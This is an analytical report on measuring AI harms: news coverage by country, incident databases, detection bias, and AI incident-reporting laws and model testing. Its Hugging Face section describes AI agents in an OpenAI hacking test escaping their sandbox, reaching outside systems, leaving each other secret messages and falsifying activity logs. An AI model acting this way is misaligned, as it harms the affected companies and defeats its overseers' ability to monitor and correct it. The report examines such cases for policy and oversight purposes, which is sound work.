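Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared English-language outlets in six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They searched GDELT, an open index of world news, for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned any of 40 AI-related terms. After removing aggregators and press releases, they had 178,172 links but could download only 31,252 articles, because the others had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. GPT-4o then found 12,385 articles that described a negative impact of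 AI and sorted the impacts into seven categories of risk. On 300 hand-labelled impacts, the model scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered each category. An article can appear in several rows.

| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
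| Malicious use | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| System failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. South African outlets gave the most attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses and inequality. Outlets in Britain, Australia, India and Israel gave the most to malicious use. Human-computer interaction, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, received the least attention in every country, as one would expect of a harm that develops slowly.

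The individual national figures need more caution than the tests suggest. American outlets supplied 64.5% of the articles, while South African outlets supplied only 206, or 1.7%. With so few articles, South Africa's 45% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so its difference from the American 37% is of borderline statistical significance. India's lower figure is based on 1,255 articles, and its difference from the American figure is much too large to be due to chance.

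A single outlet can also skew a country's results. *Daily Maverick* supplied 148 of the South African articles, and the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli ones. Newspapers within one country can differ almost as much as countries do. When Allaham and colleagues grouped American outlets by political leaning, socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 26% of articles from right-wing outlets and 40% from centre-right ones. A study with three South African outlets can't separate a national concern from the interests of one newsroom.

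The country labels also describe the publisher rather than where the harm occurred. A *Times of India* article about a lawsuit in California would count as Indian. A few labels are wrong, since the list of American outlets includes Singapore's Channel NewsAsia and Britain's *The Economist*.

The English-only sample omits news that Indians read in Hindi or South Africans read in isiZulu, and it leaves out Latin America altogether. The 40 search terms narrow it further. The researchers took 31 from *New York Times* articles and nine from articles in the AIID, so a local story that described a harmful system in other words would not have matched.

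But such a sample is well suited to the narrower question of how American dominance of the English-language press affects coverage, because the AIID also depends almost entirely on English-language media. When all 12,385 articles are pooled, so that American outlets dominate, 36% cover socioeconomic and environmental harm and 33% cover malicious use. When each country gets equal weight, both shares are about 35%. American dominance therefore seems to have little effect on the broad mix of harms that readers see, although it has a far greater effect on where the stories come from.

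Just four Indian outlets supplied 10% of all the articles in the sample, which also suggests that the small number of Indian incidents in AIAAIC is not due to a lack of interest among Indian editors. Some of those articles must have been about events abroad, but a database editor who read the four outlets regularly would probably find Indian incidents too.

### Which companies the records name

Car makers and large internet platforms were long the companies that appeared most often in the AIID. Agarwal and Nene counted 657 incidents in May 2024 by deployer, the organisation that put the system into use. Tesla had 39 (6%), Facebook 36 (6%), Google 28 (4%), Amazon 21 (3%), OpenAI 20 (3%) and the robotaxi company Cruise 12 (2%). Together these six accounted for 24% of the incidents, so the database was less concentrated in a few companies than its reputation might suggest.

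*Whose Risks Count?*, which combines records from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM up to September 2026, ranks OpenAI second among named companies, behind Google's parent, Alphabet. OpenAI was fifth in the earlier count. Among companies that do not file with the US securities regulator, TikTok, Anthropic and X followed OpenAI. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because AIM supplied about two thirds of the newer set and the newer count includes companies that provided a system as well as those that deployed it.

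Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the paper's 1,901 matched incidents, but only about 16% of its full set of 9,001. Matched incidents are those for which the researchers could find a company's securities filings from both before and after the event. In the full set, 6,771 incidents involve no company that files with the regulator. The five companies' share of the full set would be at most 20%, even if every incident that the researchers dropped for lack of filings also involved one of them.

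The researchers could not identify a provider or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use (45%). Fake videos seldom show which software made them, whereas chatbots and cars are branded. Company counts therefore overrepresent companies whose products victims and reporters can recognise, and may miss the makers of obscure image generators entirely.

Even when the company involved is known, the counts depend on how incidents are attributed. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of Instagram accounts. The AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers, while *Whose Risks Count?* counts only Meta. When a company builds a product on another developer's model, the paper attributes the product's incidents to that company. Counting the model developers too would have added 53 incidents to its matched set.

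### Why companies that look for problems appear worse

Car makers that learn of more crashes report more of them. The same detection effect makes any company that monitors itself and publishes its findings look worse than one that does neither. This effect can reverse a comparison between companies, as in the example of two invented companies.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 3,000 |
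| Share the company detects | 60% | 10% |
| Share of those it publishes | 50% | 10% |
| Published events | 300 | 30 |

Company Y causes three times as much harm as Company X but appears ten times safer. Trends can mislead in the same way. If Company X halved its harmful events to 500 in a year, detected 90% of them and published all those it detected, its published count would rise from 300 to 450.

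*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes this bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on moderation, account bans and reports to a US child-protection centre. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about an eighth. If OpenAI also became better at detecting violations, the true rate of violations fell further, but the published figures do not show how much its detection changed. Anthropic made no reports to the child-protection centre in 2023, which could equally mean that it had few users, that it did little monitoring or that there was no abuse to report.

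Moderation figures also combine harm that occurred with harm that was prevented, and they sometimes include the effects of product changes. In 2024, more than 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative came from withdrawing a feature that made shared chats discoverable. The paper excludes these actions because they would have far outnumbered the rest. OpenAI's raw total is therefore a poor basis for comparing its safety record with a rival's.

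The same problem affects accounts of AI agents that break out of their limits. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examine cases from May to September 2026 in which agents being trained or tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reached real outside systems. They caution that disclosure determined which cases they could study. Even a developer that discloses openly will undercount such cases, because it can publish only those that somebody noticed.

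It is unclear how much the detection effect influences the main incident databases, which depend mostly on journalists. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents in their securities filings, so filings can contribute very little. Blog posts and safety reports may contribute more, because the press writes about them. Anthropic's high position fits this explanation, since the company has far fewer users than TikTok and publishes extensively about its models' failures. Unusual press interest or a higher rate of harm could also explain its position, and the counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

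### How far company concentration reflects market share

Some concentration in the records is expected because a few companies have most of the users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that three providers account for over 80% of business deployments of general-purpose AI models. If their products accounted for a similar share of the incidents in those deployments, the records would be concentrated without being biased.

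Counting incidents per vehicle instead of total incidents can reverse a ranking of companies. Tesla had 39 incidents in the AIID in May 2024, more than three times Cruise's 12. But Cruise had only 950 vehicles when it recalled the software of its whole fleet in late 2023, according to *Whose Risks Count?*, while Tesla had sold millions of cars. Cruise therefore had about 13 incidents per thousand vehicles. Even if only a million Teslas had been on the road, Tesla would have had about 0.04 per thousand, less than 1/300 of Cruise's rate.

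That does not make a Cruise car 300 times as dangerous, because Cruise's cars drove themselves through cities for much of the day, whereas Tesla's driver-assistance system operates for only part of a car's journeys, with a person at the wheel. Miles driven under software control would be a better denominator than vehicles. The two companies' incidents also differ in how likely they are to be recorded, since a robotaxi that blocks a city street is more likely to make the news than a minor Tesla collision on a motorway.

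Public usage figures for chatbots are hard to compare. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* had monthly user counts for Google's Gemini but weekly counts for ChatGPT. Counts of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, are higher for models that reason at length before answering, and Google's are higher still because it runs AI on every search. Figures for business spending on models leave out consumers and any models that companies run in-house. OpenAI was the only company for which the paper could compare a measure of violations with the same company's message count.

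To tell whether OpenAI has more incidents than its market share would predict, researchers would need incident counts without duplicates and the number of conversations on each company's products, both covering the same period and countries. They would also need to compare similar products, because no single measure of use suits chatbots, cars and face recognition.

If those data showed that a company had 40% of the conversations and 60% of the incidents, the excess could still come from a riskier product, closer press attention or more candid disclosure. Abraham and colleagues use Google search trends to help separate changes in public attention from changes in risk, and researchers could try this on individual companies. A more direct method would be to have independent reviewers grade a random sample of conversations from every company by the same criteria. If the company's rate of harmful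 conversations were no higher than its rivals', the excess would have to come from how its incidents reach the databases.

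## What reporting laws cover and leave out

Incident databases depend mostly on journalists, so a legal duty to report could add harms that never make the news. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws create such a duty. The state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, share most of their wording and apply only to developers of the largest models. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, so most of the world's AI systems were outside any reporting scheme. Vietnam appears to be an exception. Its AI law, in effect since March 2026, has provisions on reporting serious incidents to the government.

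### Who must report, and to whom

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, with a related duty on deployers | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and major infrastructure failures | Authority of the member state where it happened |
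| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The Illinois row is based on the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted version. All three state texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

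The EU's definition of a serious incident is the broadest in the table. It includes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues object that it still leaves out many harms most people would call serious. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, so it is the only one of the five provisions aimed at ordinary deployed systems.

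However, Article 73 may not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from August 2026, and *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) still gave that date in April. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so postponing the rules that define them would also postpone the reporting duty in practice. Article 55, by contrast, has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies under it began a year later.

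California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the five duties, only Article 55 and SB 53 are clearly in force at the end of 2026, and both concern general-purpose models from large developers.

### How bad an incident has to be

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Any of four events qualifies:

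- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

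A catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Some serious events do not meet this test. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the first trigger would not apply. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them to, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and encouraging suicide is not on the list of catastrophic conduct. The laws, like the incident databases, therefore cover accumulating harm poorly.

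A fixed victim threshold also makes incidents in large markets more likely to be reportable. Suppose a model's failure seriously injures one in 10,000 users on the same day. In a country with a million users, it injures 100 people, enough to cross the 50-person threshold. In a country with 100,000 users, it injures only ten, although each user faced the same risk. The state definitions do not limit where an incident happens, so a catastrophe in Nairobi could be reportable in California. But a model with few users in any one place will rarely injure 50 of them at once.

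### Which models and developers count

The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) points out that the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU threshold but fall below the one in the state laws.

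Many leading models fall below the American threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Many of those models used far fewer, according to a Chinese news report on the statement, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

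"Most" implies that at least one model was at or above the line, which would probably make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Reporting is "encouraged, but not required" for its other general-purpose models. If a Claude model below the line contributed to a disaster that killed 60 people, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it.

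Other duties, such as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, do depend on being a frontier developer. That status also depends on who trained the model. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model has not itself used 10^26 operations, so it does not seem to qualify. A hospital or bank that only uses the model certainly does not.

Outsiders cannot easily check who is covered. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a journalist relying on them might think a model was covered when it wasn't. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. New York will help a little, because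 its regulator must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but it doesn't have to list covered models.

Frontier developers of any size must report, but their revenue affects enforcement. All three laws define a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can seek penalties for a missed report only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's penalties also apply to large developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

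A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would therefore have to report in New York but could not be fined under that provision for failing to do so. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* criticises an earlier federal draft for exempting such laboratories altogether. The bill it discusses, which is not law, would impose reporting duties on a developer from the day it crosses the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

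### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The first widely discussed test of these laws began on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. OpenAI was running them on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, in an internal test of hacking ability that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

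California did not require a report on the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the four triggers clearly did not apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena worked through the fourth, on deception, in July:

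| Element | Arnold and Llerena's assessment |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Possible, but public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did |
| The deception occurred outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking and not an attack on a real company |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to satisfy, given the limited financial harm and lack of injuries |

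Evidence published after Snow's testimony strengthened the case for the first element. In late August, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The third element remained in doubt, and the law would also require at least one of the models involved to be above the compute line.

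KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the incident fell outside SB 53 because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only deception in a test designed to produce deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This does not prove that EU law required the notice, since a company may report as a precaution. GovAI criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation after a notification, or making developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

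OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. It limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by their own agents after OpenAI did, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Reuters then linked OpenAI agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

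GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already require developers to report whether an incident involved internal use, so the harm threshold is the larger obstacle to this broader reporting. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, rules on which data developers must keep, trial protections for companies that report early and candidly, and follow-up to make sure that failures are fixed. OpenAI now wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

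### What the public sees

Even a reportable incident would probably not become public. All three state texts exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The EU's two reporting channels go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish the reports. The laws may therefore not help a researcher building a database learn about incidents that the press missed.

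The states will publish summaries instead. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated report every year from January 2027. New York's reports start a year later, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The engrossed Illinois text sets 2029 for the state's first report. Each summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

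If California's first summary lists no critical safety incidents, readers will learn very little about 2026 from it, because the state has already decided that the year's best-known AI breach did not qualify as one. The summary will also not measure how much AI was used, so readers could not calculate an incident rate.

Each law also requires the state to create a channel for the public to report incidents, which is the only way a victim or a deployer's employee could report one. But the agencies must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. The same definition of a critical safety incident applies to both.

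### Why lawmakers kept the duties narrow

In SB 53, California's legislature says it wanted to learn of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require new legislation.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill further to address opponents' concerns: they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped independent audits.

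A compute threshold has a practical advantage because developers can predict before training whether the law will cover them. A model's capabilities and the harm it will cause are harder to predict. A small emergency office may also review ten serious reports more carefully than ten thousand minor ones.

The cost argument is weaker for reporting than for heavier duties, because a state report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena argue that this duty could cover far more events, with narrow triggers kept for demanding disclosures. They add that a law requiring reports only after mass casualties will mostly give the government information it already has. To limit costs, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and a brief initial notice when a company is busy containing an incident.

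When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned in a message quoted by KQED that focusing on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

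Widening the triggers would not help with harms that developers never learn about. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and RAISE place duties only on model developers. Neither law requires a report from an employer whose AI tool rejects qualified applicants or a clinic whose AI tool misses a diagnosis. None of GovAI's seven recommendations would require them to report.

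Reporting laws can cover the ordinary use of AI. The American rules on automated-driving crashes, for example, cover many crashes that kill nobody. Santoro considers driving the one area of AI where regulators can calculate meaningful incident rates, because they can also find out how many miles the vehicles drove. In hiring, by contrast, American employers don't have to disclose when AI helped to screen an applicant, and vendors don't report how many decisions their tools influence. Reporting every error would be a heavy burden for a small employer, but reporting how many people a system has screened would be much easier.

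### How the laws would treat an unfair lender

Suppose a lender in a country without a reporting law buys a credit-scoring model from a local firm. Over three years, the model wrongly rejects 40,000 customers, mostly from a few poor districts. The model is different in the middle row of the table, and the location is different in the last row.

| Version | The three state laws | Article 55 | Article 73 |
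|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built model, country without a law | No report | No report | No report |
| Lender uses a chatbot model above 10^26 operations, same country | No report | Report unlikely | No report |
| Purpose-built model, lender in the EU | No report | No report | Possible report, once the high-risk rules apply |

The original case meets no part of the state test. A scoring model is not general-purpose, its training takes a tiny fraction of the computing power the test requires, the lender is not a frontier developer, and a refused loan is neither an injury nor damage to property. If the lender used a frontier model, only the first two parts would be met. The model's developer would then have a reporting duty in principle, but it would probably never hear of the refusals, and they would not count as a critical safety incident even if it did. Article 55 would still apply to the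 developer, though whether it covers harm outside the EU is doubtful.

Article 73 comes closest to covering these refusals, because credit scoring is a high-risk use and discriminatory refusals could breach laws on fundamental rights, though refusals that were only inaccurate might not. If the vendor also sold the model in Portugal and discovered the fault there, it would report the Portuguese refusals to the Portuguese authority. Article 73 would not require it to tell the regulator in the first lender's country about the other 40,000 refusals.

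## Which models are tested, by whom and for what

Testing could cover the models and harms that incident databases and reporting laws miss, but testers have limited time and spend much of it on models from a few well-known developers. The harms they look for also depend on who they are. Developers test their own models (first-party evaluation), while academics and other outsiders test the models they can access (third-party evaluation). A small number of specialists and government institutes look for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking.

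### What developers and outsiders publish about social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what had been published by October 2025 about general-purpose models from 54 developers. They read 186 first-party reports that accompanied new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely third-party. Annotators then scored how much each source reported on seven kinds of social impact:

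- 0: nothing
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2: concrete results, with little explanation of the method
- 3: enough detail to understand the test or repeat it

The scores measure how thoroughly a test is described, so a badly designed test can still score 3. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

That comparison makes developers look worse than they are at describing tests. A developer that reports nothing about privacy gets a zero for privacy, but an outsider who never tested for privacy isn't counted. According to the paper's appendix, developers reported nothing at release in 67% of the possible cases. Where they did report something, their average score works out at about 1.7, so roughly half of the gap comes from developers reporting nothing and half from their thinner descriptions.

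Outside evaluators also leave many gaps, as the number of evaluations on each subject shows. An evaluation here is one model's result on one subject in one source.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
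| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Half of the third-party evaluations test for sensitive content. An academic, one of ten people interviewed by Reuel and colleagues, said that companies focus on toxicity because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do. Another interviewee, from a start-up, said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure. Outsiders can test for sensitive content by prompting a model, but they cannot find out what a developer paid its data labellers unless somebody tells them, so more third-party testing would add little to the last row of the table.

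### Which developers get the attention

Outsiders tested American models most and Chinese models second. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to popularity, though they note that reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to get. Individual companies differ more than the country ranking suggests.

| Developer | Average first-party score at release | Third-party evaluations | Releases in the sample |
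|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 242 | 15 |
| Cohere | 1.00 | 52 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 66 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 184 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0.33 | 216 | 10 |
| Baidu | 0.14 | 3 | 2 |
| Ant Group | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had about 22 third-party evaluations per release, more than Google or Anthropic. Baidu, another large Chinese company, had fewer than two. So Chinese models as a group are not neglected, but attention varies at least as much among Chinese companies as between countries. The outside evaluations of Alibaba's models also filled a gap, since the company itself published little.

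Meta averaged 1.18 and OpenAI 0.74. Eleven of the 54 developers, including xAI, Tencent and SenseTime, scored zero on everything.

The sample probably understates how many models nobody tests. Reuel and colleagues drew their candidates from leaderboards, transparency indexes and similar lists, and they acknowledge that this favours visible models. An untested model that appears on no leaderboard was therefore unlikely to be counted. The sample includes one developer from South Asia, the Indian company Sarvam AI, and none from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

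### Why reporting on bias and the environment declined

Developers used to publish more about some of these subjects. The average first-party score for environmental cost was at least 2 in the middle of 2022 and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. The early quarters contain only four or five models each, and the rise in the bias score rests on a single quarter with 11 models, which is too little to establish a recovery.

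Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same companies and found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic, so an influx of developers that disclose less may not fully explain the lower averages. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

Interviewees gave some reasons. An employee of one company said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because the subject has become touchy. These are individual impressions, and only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies. All ten were in North America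 or Europe.

Later reports can partly make up for sparse reporting at a model's release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after launch, when many people had already chosen to use the model.

### Who tests for catastrophic risks

Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons. A different group of evaluators conducts these tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of this work that relies on non-public information, such as early access to a model. These evaluators mainly test whether a model has capabilities that pose biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks and, increasingly, whether it tends to deceive.

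Participation in outside testing is voluntary. As of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind also used outside evaluators but disclosed less about them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party test of a Chinese system before its release.

Even the favoured models get a fairly shallow examination. Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks, and often have only days. Most can send prompts and read the answers but cannot inspect the model's internals or training data. They also depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model, which may discourage harsh conclusions.

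Developers' own policies focus on similar dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, with scores ranging from 8% to 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified, because their policies started from fixed categories such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

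Anthropic ranked first in that assessment and Cohere last. On social impacts the order was reversed, and Cohere scored about twice as high as Anthropic. Both studies assess documents rather than the tests themselves, but a company can evidently be among the more open developers about one kind of harm and among the least open about another.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Government institutes have started to fill the gap in outside testing of Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The article, by a former State Department official who wants restrictions on Chinese AI, adds that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from Britain's AI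 Security Institute (UK AISI). Until 2026, the institute had published only on American systems.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

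The assessment was quick and informative, but it covered only hacking and used few benchmarks. Someone deciding whether to use Kimi K3 in a clinic or a school would learn almost nothing from it about bias, privacy or bad medical advice.

It is also unclear how the institutes choose which models to test. DeepSeek's downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% in the months before CAISI reported on its models in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, so wide use could explain that choice. But it cannot explain the test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which CAISI noted was downloaded less than 5% as often in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was in its own. Capability and rivalry with China are more likely reasons. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary described them as an evaluation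 of "American vs. adversary AI".

A first test can reveal a lot, whatever the tester's motive. In a test of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, DeepSeek's models went along with 94% of malicious prompts and American models with 8%, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

Published reports also undercount the tests that take place. Just Security's author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In China, the state research institute CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, rating two high-risk and nine medium-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the results in CAICT's later report are anonymised, so a buyer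 often cannot tell which model failed.

### Whether anyone tests modified copies

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on new data) and publish the result under a new name. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had over 100,000 such derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates derivatives before people use them.

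A good safety result for an original model may not hold for fine-tuned versions, because even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that small models from Meta and Mistral became less safe, and their test results less consistent, after training on ordinary English instructions with all safety-related questions removed.

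Researchers made those copies themselves, but in *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested copies that other people had published. They found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models and chose a varied set from two families, Llama and Qwen. They tested 14 models, including the official versions, on 15 benchmarks.

Models in the Llama group scored on average 4.9 percentage points lower on safety than Meta's official chat model. The Qwen group showed no average loss. But the Llama average includes Meta's raw model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It scored 17.5 points lower and is not a typical modified copy. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, mostly because one copy lost 14.2. Of the other six, five lost between 1 and 6 points and one gained 6.2.

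The average therefore does not reliably predict the safety of any particular derivative. It also does not estimate the safety of all 2,700 derivatives, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented ones and deliberately included some that their makers had trained to be unsafe.

Companies that host models do not necessarily test them. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety evaluation to the customer, according to Just Security. A small business that rents such a model may wrongly assume that someone has checked it.

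### The case for concentrating on flagship models

A flagship model is a leading developer's best-known and most widely used model. There is a serious argument for testing flagships much more than other models, and Brundage and colleagues supply several parts of it:

1. Scrutiny is scarce.
2. The gravest risks come from the most capable models.
3. The most-used models reach the most people.
4. Testing should therefore concentrate on flagship models, which tend to be both capable and widely used.

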